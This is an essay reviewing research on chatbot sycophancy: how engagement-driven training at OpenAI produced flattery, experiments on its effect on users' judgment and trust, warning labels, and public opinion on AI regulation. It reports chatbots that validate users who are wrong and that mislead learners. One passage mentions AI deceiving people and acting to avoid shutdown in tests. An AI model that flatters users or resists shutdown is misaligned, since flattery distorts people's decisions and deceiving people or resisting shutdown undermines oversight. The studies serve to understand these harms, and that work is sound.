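Experiments suggest that people like agreeable chatbots and expect to return to them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the model and their intention to return, and warned that this could encourage companies to make sycophantic models.

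People who say they intend to return to a chatbot may not do so. The researchers who ran the three-chatbot test also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people. Compared with people who talked to a neutral chatbot, those who talked to a sycophantic one became more inclined to take personal problems to it, relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. But the researchers scheduled a conversation every other day, so the study can't show who would have come back unprompted.

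OpenAI's own data offer more direct evidence on whether agreement increases use. HH brought people back more often in a test on real users, and Schechner and colleagues report that training on user signals raised the number of people who used ChatGPT daily. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Neither result isolates the effect of agreement, because HH also had changes to memory and fresher data, and training on user signals may have improved GPT-4o's formatting or made its style clearer as well as making it more flattering. OpenAI has not published the figures.

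Agreement can also put people off. In Noshin and colleagues' collection, about as much of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behavior (10.0%) as negative (9.5%), again by keyword estimate. Some people valued the validation in a crisis. Others moved to rival chatbots, stopped discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, or wrote instructions to make it argue back. Such instructions made up about 8% of the discussion. The A/B testers who liked HH and the users who mocked it a few days later may have been different people, or the same people at different times, since praise can become tiresome with repetition. OpenAI conceded something like this when it wrote that it had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

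GPT-5 comes closest to a test in the other direction because it was less agreeable. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users 5% by year's end. Platformer also reported the goal and wrote that ChatGPT's usage had plateaued since the summer. But Google's Gemini grew from 450 million to 650 million monthly users between July and October, so competition could explain the plateau just as well as GPT-5's manner.

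When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. The figure understates demand, since OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, but it still suggests that a small group with very strong feelings accounted for much of the protest.

Agreeable chatbots probably do get more use from some people, at least in the short run. Only the companies can measure how large this effect is across hundreds of millions of people and how long it lasts.

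### Could the company switch it off?

OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery in about three days. The change to the system prompt reduced much of it within hours, and the rollback removed the rest of what the update had added. An instruction can suppress a tendency that the model learned in training, so this improvement does not confirm the Reddit user's belief that the old system prompt caused the problem.

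The remaining sycophancy was harder to remove because the March version was sycophantic too. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), experts saw no easy fix for chatbots that are too eager to please. GPT-5 came out four months after the reversal. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab compared it with GPT-4o, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

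Sycophancy can be rare in a chatbot, since some Claude models hardly ever agreed inappropriately in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI still had none in its release process in 2025. The engagement explanation could still account for the difference if Anthropic had less to gain from flattery. By late 2025 it had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients, and a company that sells to businesses may care less whether lonely users come back every evening. Nobody has tested whether the business model or the earlier testing explains the difference.

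Companies can greatly reduce sycophancy if they measure it and accept the drawbacks, though no single setting turns it off. For OpenAI, going back to a model from before March meant worse performance in mathematics, science and coding, and GPT-5 angered customers. These reasons to hesitate are as much commercial as technical.

### Where the training explanation excuses too much

The training explanation gets a good deal right. OLMo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit with no consumer business like ChatGPT's to protect. Its base model still sided with users' opinions, and the released version did so more often. If flattery came only from the pursuit of engagement, OLMo 3 should have flattered users much less, although it may have learned some flattery from the AI models that wrote part of its training data.

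The explanation goes wrong when people move from "nobody programmed the chatbot to flatter" to "nobody chose this". Preference tuning favors whatever earns a high reward, but people decide what earns it. OpenAI wrote that the reward signals and their relative weights determine how the model behaves at the end of training. Its staff chose to add the thumbs-up signal, decided how much it should count, and picked the tests that a model had to pass. These were technical decisions, but also decisions about what kind of product to sell, and they can lead to flattery even if nobody wanted it.

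Choices like this look worse when someone has warned against them. Schechner and colleagues report that some OpenAI staff warned before the April update that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe, but that engineers kept relying on those signals because GPT-4o was so popular. Families who have since sued OpenAI accuse it of putting engagement before safety. The company says it has changed its training to limit the weight of user feedback and now treats behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

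In December 2025, under pressure from Google, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where the company should be. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warmer without being overly agreeable. The new safeguards may work, but if a later model trained this way flatters people, OpenAI will not be able to call it an unforeseen side effect, because in May 2025 it published an explanation of how that happens.

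## Do mistaken theories lead people to trust chatbots wrongly?

A man who keeps canceling on his friend may ask a chatbot whether he did anything wrong, trust the answer, and decide not to apologize. He may also think the chatbot is capable and honest, and be willing to ask it again. He may trust the company that makes it, or the government that is supposed to oversee that company. People can have one kind of trust without the others, so a survey about trust in AI companies can't show whether people follow a chatbot's advice.

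When someone asks a chatbot whether he was right in a dispute, the weight its agreement deserves depends on how often it also sides with people who are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested 11 models on posts from "Am I the Asshole?" whose writers the Reddit community had judged to be at fault. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Suppose that they also side with 80% of people who are in the right (an invented figure), and that the person asking thinks he is as likely to be right as wrong. A reply in his favor should then raise his estimate that he is right to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.51), or about 61%. If an adviser also sided with 80% of people in the right but with only 10% of people in the wrong, a favorable reply should raise it to about 89%. Someone who mistakes the chatbot for that stricter adviser will trust its agreement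 too much.

### How flattery affects judgment

The same project ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed but GPT-4o had not. Some participants read a reply that took their side, and others read one that said they were in the wrong. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

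People who got replies that agreed with them felt more in the right, by 2.04 points on a 7-point scale for the imagined conflicts and 1.04 for their own. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet in both experiments they rated the replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more.

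These figures compare a chatbot that always approves with one that always condemns. The researchers did not include a neutral version because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. They also did not establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a later experiment, with 1,099 people, that used a neutral chatbot for comparison. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from how right people feel, but the result suggests that the first experiments may overstate the effect of flattery alone.

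There is some evidence that a mistaken theory contributes to misplaced trust in chatbots. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* reports that participants called the agreeing chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. In a third experiment, added in the published version, agreeing replies influenced people more if they considered the adviser objective. But people judged the adviser's objectivity after reading the reply, so some may have called it objective because it had agreed with them.

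In the third experiment, some of the 801 participants were also told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. People who thought it came from an AI trusted its integrity less, by 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and its competence less, by 0.56 points. Replies that agreed with participants influenced both groups about equally, so people can trust a chatbot less and still be influenced by it.

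### Failing to notice

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognize a sycophantic chatbot from its behavior. In the study, 24 undergraduates new to machine learning each tried to repair two programs with four planted errors apiece. They used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, spending 10 to 15 minutes with each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a hidden summary of the student's misconceptions. The only difference was an added instruction encouraging one of them to be sycophantic.

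Students using the less sycophantic chatbot achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. Those using the sycophantic one achieved 4.8%, which is not clearly better than doing nothing. Results varied widely between students. The gap is probably smaller in everyday use, because an ordinary chatbot would not get a list of the user's misconceptions. The researchers also encouraged students to tell the chatbot their own hypotheses, which gave it something to agree with.

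Only 7 of the 24 students noticed a difference connected with sycophancy, such as one chatbot offering fewer alternative ideas. Another 5 noticed some other difference, such as formatting or tone, and 12 noticed no difference. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, though 24 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Some saw that they had done worse with one chatbot but blamed their own questions. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had suggested no alternatives because the student had not asked open-ended questions.

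Many of these students already knew that chatbots flatter. In the interviews, 12 described real chatbots contradicting themselves to keep agreeing with users, but 8 of those 12 had not noticed sycophancy in the experiment. One explained that it is easy to catch a chatbot's mistakes in a field you know well, but that they couldn't tell in this task. These students had a roughly correct theory but could not apply it, because recognizing unwarranted agreement requires knowing that you are wrong.

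The sycophantic chatbot did much less damage to the accuracy of frequent LLM users' beliefs about the program, although these users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy. Their habits may have protected them. For example, two of the students said they always asked for the drawbacks of an idea.

### Why a more accurate chatbot can earn less trust

One of Bo's students insisted that a program did not have a certain fault. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it did, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable. The student trusted the answer too little because it was unwelcome.

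*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, published in November 2026, looked for this pattern in larger groups. The study compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In the first test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to give wrong answers to questions. The accurate version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

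Then 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On 5-point scales, they rated the accurate version 3.66 on average for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the unmodified one. The sycophantic versions did not score reliably higher than the unmodified one, which was already quite agreeable.

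These ratings don't show that people distrust accuracy, because the policy questions had no right answers and participants had no chance to see that the accurate version was accurate. The instructions also changed both how often that version agreed and its tone, and people may have just disliked the tone. Trust had little to do with influence, since people changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with little difference between versions. In a separate study, 198 people drafted two emails, and the final quality was about the same whichever version had given them feedback.

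### Comfort rather than advice

Some people who prefer a sycophantic chatbot may not be mistaken about its advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, from May 2026, reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. It gives many results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 58% of the other group.

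In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal problem. They wanted emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information from both about equally. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They felt the sycophantic one gave more emotional support (0.54) and recognition (0.73), but no more useful information.

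In a third study, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had discussed the matter enough (0.26) and expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (0.18). In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others.

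They were more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot largely because they felt understood by it, which accounted for about 59% of the effect in the researchers' analysis. Feeling more certain did not explain the effect, though it should have mattered more if the main cause had been a false belief that the chatbot was a good judge. But they also said they were more likely to act on its advice, so comfort can still lead someone to follow bad advice.

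### What happens when people are told

If a mistaken theory causes people to trust sycophantic answers, correcting the theory should reduce that trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o for eight turns. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw one stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw that warning and a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

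The table shows how much each group differed from the group with no banner, as Cohen's *d*. An asterisk marks a difference larger than chance would easily explain.

| What people rated | AI label only | Warning about agreement | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | below 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its competence | below 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
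| Its objectivity | below 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | below 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The warnings made people trust the product slightly less, but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that a *d* of 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. Given the data, the warning about agreement could have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.19, so the experiment can't exclude a modest benefit. The result is precise enough to rule out such a benefit only for the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair.

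It is also unclear how much the warnings corrected people's theories. They reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only 0.11, so many people probably still saw it as fairly neutral. Convincing people that the chatbot would take anyone's side might have a larger effect on their judgment. The banners also described what the chatbot might do, but did not explain why, help people tell which replies were unreliable, or suggest a check, such as describing the quarrel again from the friend's side.

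Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. Flattery may work through feelings rather than considered judgment, and the warnings did not change how much people felt understood and cared for. They cite marketing research by Chan and Sengupta suggesting that flattery influences people even when they recognize that it is insincere. People may also accept that chatbots mislead others but doubt that chatbots mislead them.

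Explaining how chatbots work might help more than a warning, but there is little evidence for this so far. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not stop people from relying too much on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Chen and colleagues' video about how LLMs work may have made people more alert to contradictions, but it did not much change how often they followed a fictitious chatbot overall. Both studies tested factual or problem-solving advice, not flattery about a person's own conduct.

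The experiments so far suggest that failing to notice sycophancy matters more than holding a wrong theory about its cause. A person can know that chatbots flatter, trust them less for it, and still feel vindicated by a particular reply. Believing that the chatbot is neutral may make this worse, but none of these experiments changed that belief enough to find out.

### Discounting too much

Some people react to sycophancy by ignoring what a chatbot says. In about 1.3% of the discussion in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, users reported that ChatGPT's willingness to validate anything had made its feedback meaningless. Some users lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realized their confidence had rested on flattery. Three of Bo's students treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a sign that an answer might be wrong, and one said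 they would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

People can reasonably discount a sycophantic chatbot's praise, but they would be mistaken to discount its criticism. In the example at the start of this section, the chatbot sides with 80% of people who are in the right and 51% of those in the wrong, so it criticizes 20% and 49%. If it criticizes the man, the chance that he is in the wrong rises from 50% to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.20), or about 71%. This chatbot's criticism is stronger evidence than its agreement. Distrusting all chatbots would also be a mistake, because some rarely agree inappropriately, as was true of some Claude models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test.

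Other people avoid chatbots for personal advice altogether. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about 15 situations involving health or relationships. For any given situation, LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, and sycophancy was among their reasons for not using one. The comparison group had only 13 people, so this figure is very uncertain. Some LGBTQ+ participants thought chatbots might be less biased against them than the people they knew.

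Whether avoiding a chatbot is a mistake depends on what other support a person has. Someone with candid friends loses little by ignoring a chatbot that flatters them. But someone who has no supportive friends and can't afford a therapist may be choosing between flawed advice and none, and could reasonably use the chatbot while discounting its praise.

Validation can also be useful in itself. Two of Bo's students said that a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions. In the three-week study, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, but they felt no better understood by other people and became no more open to being wrong. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery and knows it is flattery holds no mistaken theory, but they would be mistaken to take the comfort as a sign that they were right in the quarrel.

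### Trust in companies and government

People can rely on a chatbot without trusting the company behind it. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In the same survey, 49% used chatbots, including 20% who had sought medical advice from them and 10% who had sought emotional support or advice. So at least 8% of adults, and probably many more, use chatbots while doubting the companies.

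Even more people, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The national figures don't show that the two parties reversed positions. Each party here includes the independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
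| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Republicans then became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats became much less confident. The change of president could explain these opposite shifts, which people's beliefs about how chatbots work could hardly do. Confidence in companies also split along party lines, and the total stayed at 59% even though OpenAI had publicly withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered users between the surveys.

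Pew did not ask people why they lacked confidence, so the survey can't show how many suspect companies of making chatbots agreeable on purpose. Distrust of companies may not lead people to support stricter rules, since 67% of Americans also doubt the government that would have to write and enforce them.

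## Do beliefs about how AI works change how much regulation people want?

People who trust neither AI companies nor the government might still demand a law if they thought they knew who had caused a problem and what would stop it. Political scientists made this argument about other issues long before chatbots existed. Most of the evidence on AI concerns how worried people are or how many facts they know, and only a few experiments have tried to change what people believe.

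### From a cause to a culprit

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people come to see a hardship as a matter for government when they can trace it to human action. She classified causal stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. If a company acts on purpose, the cause is intentional when the company intends the result and inadvertent when it doesn't. An accidental cause involves neither. In a mechanical cause, a machine, or a person acting like one, carries out what someone else intended.

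The two explanations of agreeable chatbots fit this scheme, since the cause is intentional in the engagement explanation and inadvertent in the training explanation. People who believe the engagement explanation have someone to blame and a reason to want something banned. Those who believe the training explanation may be content with better testing, although people also blame companies for carelessness.

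Stone also argued that politicians and campaigners promote whichever story supports the remedy they already want, so the demand can come before the theory.

In experiments described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Shanto Iyengar tested how television news affects whom people hold responsible for social problems. People who watched reports about individual poor people tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty, while people who watched reports about general trends tended to hold society responsible. By analogy, people might blame different parties for the same flattering chatbot depending on whether they saw a report about one lonely user or about a company's training methods.

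People often think they understand a policy better than they do. In experiments by Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, people who had to explain in detail how a policy worked became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions. People who only listed reasons for their views did not become more moderate. By this reasoning, a supporter of a law against flattering chatbots might support it less strongly after trying to explain how the law would work.

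But FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two attempts to reproduce the finding, both unsuccessful. In one, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three close replications of the original experiments, with their analyses fixed in advance, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. So there is little reason to expect that explaining how AI rules work would, by itself, calm people down. Moreover, Fernbach and colleagues asked about how policies work, whereas a folk theory of chatbots is about how the technology itself works.

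### Do people who know more want more rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, and national averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulation than others, after the researchers accounted for age, education, income and several attitudes. But the answers were facial recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes, and someone could know all three and still believe that a chatbot looks up its replies in a database. The result suggests that people who follow AI news want more regulation, but it doesn't show that beliefs about how AI works cause that support.

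*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found a larger difference. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Respondents judged whether AI could already do each of 16 things, and the firm grouped respondents by how many they got right. It then described two kinds of future system, "expert-level AI" that would work on its own as well as skilled professionals, and "superhuman AI" that would far exceed the best humans at almost every mental task.

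| Share of each group who said that | High score (24% of sample) | Moderate score (61%) | Low score (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Superhuman AI should never exist, or only after proof that it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
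| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

The scoring partly builds in this result. To get full marks, a respondent had to say that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. Both answers are correct, since researchers have observed these behaviors in tests. But a person who believes that AI resists being switched off has reason to fear losing control of it. If two people knew equally much about translation and film recommendations, the one with the more alarming view of AI would still score higher. The published results don't show how large the gap would be without these items.

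High scorers were also more likely than low scorers to call a benefit a good reason to develop AI (last row of the table), so some of the gap may instead come from low scorers having weaker opinions or being less sure. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gaps for risks were mostly larger than those for benefits. The groups also differed in age and education. Among high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had a college degree, while 78% of low scorers had no degree. The survey firm did not adjust for these differences.

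Other measures of knowledge in the same survey suggest the opposite. Among people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development. The figure was 52% among people who worked in AI or machine learning, and 39% among both daily users of AI and low scorers. People who work in AI have a professional stake in its development, and some of the self-described experts probably overrated themselves. But daily users have plenty of experience of AI, and Bryson Gillette notes that their views resembled those of low scorers.

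Low scorers gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Their second most supported approach, after "heavily regulated development", was an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, yet 39% also supported development without restrictions. People who hold both views have probably not worked out a theory that leads to either. High scorers most favored regulating AI the way governments regulate medicines.

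Comparing the public with people who build AI avoids some of these measurement problems. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when AI systems might have subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel, and the two groups made similar forecasts. The typical researcher put the chance that such a system already existed at 1%, and the typical member of the public put it at 5%. For such a system existing by 2034, the estimates were 25% and 30%.

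The public wanted stricter policy than the researchers did. Among the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were split, with 41% in favor and 40% against. A ban divided the public, with 31% in favor and 41% against, while 66% of researchers opposed it. Different forecasts can't explain much of this disagreement. Researchers understand AI better, which could make them calmer, but restrictions would also burden them more. The survey can't separate these explanations.

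### Worry and trust

How much risk people see in AI predicts their policy views better than how much they know about it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. It combined answers to several questions into one score for support for slowing AI development and another for support for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. Both scores averaged a little under 5 on a 7-point scale.

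The researchers then tried to predict these scores in three steps. Age, gender, income, politics and similar characteristics, plus exposure to AI, accounted for only 6–8% of the differences between people. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI systems raised this to 20–28%. Adding perceived risk (of harm to oneself, the country and future generations, and of extinction) raised it to 46%. With the other factors equal, someone whose perceived risk was one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary) higher scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans.

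These figures probably overstate how far worry leads to policy demands. Most of the risk and policy questions asked people to agree or disagree with statements, so people who tend to agree with anything would score high on both. Someone who wants a ban may also justify it by saying that AI is dangerous.

On its own, Bullock and colleagues' main measure of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). It predicted more support only when the researchers compared people with equal trust in companies and in AI systems. People who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, which makes them less keen on restrictions and hides the positive link. Raising trust in all institutions at once might therefore not increase demand for regulation.

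Evidence is mixed on whether distrust of companies strongly predicts demand for regulation, as it should if people want rules mainly because they suspect companies' motives. In the AIMS data, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to slow AI down, but trust no longer predicted views on bans once the researchers controlled for perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Their question was milder than one about slowing or banning AI, and someone can trust a company and still think it needs rules. They also controlled for perceived risk, which would hide part of the effect of distrust if distrust makes people see more risk and therefore want regulation.

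Lundgren and Tallberg also tested which kinds of rules people prefer. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for rules written by governments rather than firms, and for international rather than national rules, were about a quarter as strong.

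People who saw AI as risky favored safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed less over who should write the rules. This would fit a demand for safety that came from worry about outcomes rather than from a belief that companies cause harm on purpose, since that belief would give people a reason to keep companies from writing the rules. People in Brazil slightly preferred to let technology firms write the rules, while people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

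Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found a similar pattern in telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 people in Germany. They analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers depend directly on which others. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. In the model, how well informed people felt made almost no difference to whether they wanted such requirements. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable also made little difference, but it was closely linked to views on the European Union's planned AI rules. Among those who felt this fear strongly, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected it.

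Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that support for legal requirements depends strongly on whether people consider the EU's rules adequate, but the link appears weaker in their data. Support was 93% among people who found the rules too lax, 92% among those who found them appropriate and 73% among those who found them too strict. When nearly everyone wants some regulation, no belief can explain much of the difference between people. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's rules, so many were judging rules they knew little about.

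This near-unanimity also limits the role accurate theories can play. At least three-quarters of respondents in several surveys want some kind of rule, but only 28% of Americans in the Searchlight poll chose the answer that AI guesses which words come next. Many people who want rules must therefore have a wrong theory or none. Mistaken theories could still matter. Bullock and colleagues' largest model left more than half of the differences between people unexplained, and it included no question about how AI works. Some of the worry may itself come from a theory, since a person who thinks AI acts on its own has more reason to fear it.

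### Experiments that change the belief

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and finds information. In the first experiment, one group read that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, and the other read that it could do neither. In the second, Corion was described as either having feelings and senses or lacking them. The last two experiments combined these descriptions in all four possible ways.

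The descriptions greatly changed what people believed about Corion. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated its autonomy 75 if they had read that it was autonomous and 12 if they had read that it was not. Those who read that it was autonomous also saw AI in general as somewhat more harmful (Cohen's *d* = 0.28). But they were not reliably more supportive of bans on advanced AI (*d* = 0.12), and describing Corion as autonomous had no reliable effect on this support in the later experiments either. Reading that Corion was sentient increased support for bans in the second experiment, decreased it in the third and had no effect in the fourth.

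Pauketat and colleagues suggest that beliefs about one AI's abilities may have little effect on policy preferences. That is plausible, but the experiments could not have detected a small effect. In the first, perceived harm and support for bans correlated at 0.51. If perceived harm caused that support, a 0.28 rise in perceived harm should have raised support by about 0.28 × 0.51, or 0.14. This is close to the observed 0.12, and 254 people are too few to distinguish an effect that small from chance. The fourth experiment had 1,451 people, but perceived harm rose by only about 0.11, which implies an even smaller effect on support for bans.

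In the six studies of other policy questions, beliefs had an effect only when they matched the policy, but here they didn't match. Participants learned about one office assistant and then gave their views on measures such as a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Learning that an assistant can switch itself on doesn't give people an obvious reason to support that ban.

Some critics worry that describing AI in human terms misleads the public and distorts its priorities. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes people's views. Between January and May 2026, they had 718 people read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred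 to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether it is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference. The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures. The evidence favored no effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would match human teachers. People read the articles only once, so the experiment can't show how years of exposure to human-like language might affect them.

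A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. They came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost some confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which here is how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they didn't. It was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and about 37 for views on safety testing. The evidence on testing is less reliable than this suggests, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading, whereas the question about society stayed the same.

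The warnings did not reliably change whom people blamed. For both users and developers, the data favored no shift in blame by odds of between 3 and 5 to 1. In Stone's account, people need a culprit before they look for a remedy. These readers became more pessimistic about AI but did not reliably blame companies more. The articles may have emphasized the size of the dangers more than who was causing them.

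Hou and colleagues did not ask whether people wanted more regulation, and the change in views on testing could increase or decrease that demand. Someone who loses faith in safety tests might want a ban, or might see less point in a law that requires them.

### Does it matter whether the company meant it?

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closer to asking people about causes and motives in a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 US adults. It gave them background information, then arguments for and against several proposals. According to its summary, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the arguments. One proposal covered new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those on loans, medical insurance or hiring. These programs would have to pass tests run by the government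 or an approved outside body before going into general use.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports in full how many people found each argument convincing. The arguments for testing were based on different causes of harm.

| Argument for testing | Cause of the harm | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| AI may harm millions of people in ways nobody can foresee | Unpredictability | 83% |
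| Companies cut corners on safety in their rush for profit | Recklessness | 84% |
| A program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | Error | 84% |
| Insurers designed programs to reject as many claims as possible | Deliberate harm for profit | 82% |
| Programs treat some groups worse than others | Bias | 77% |

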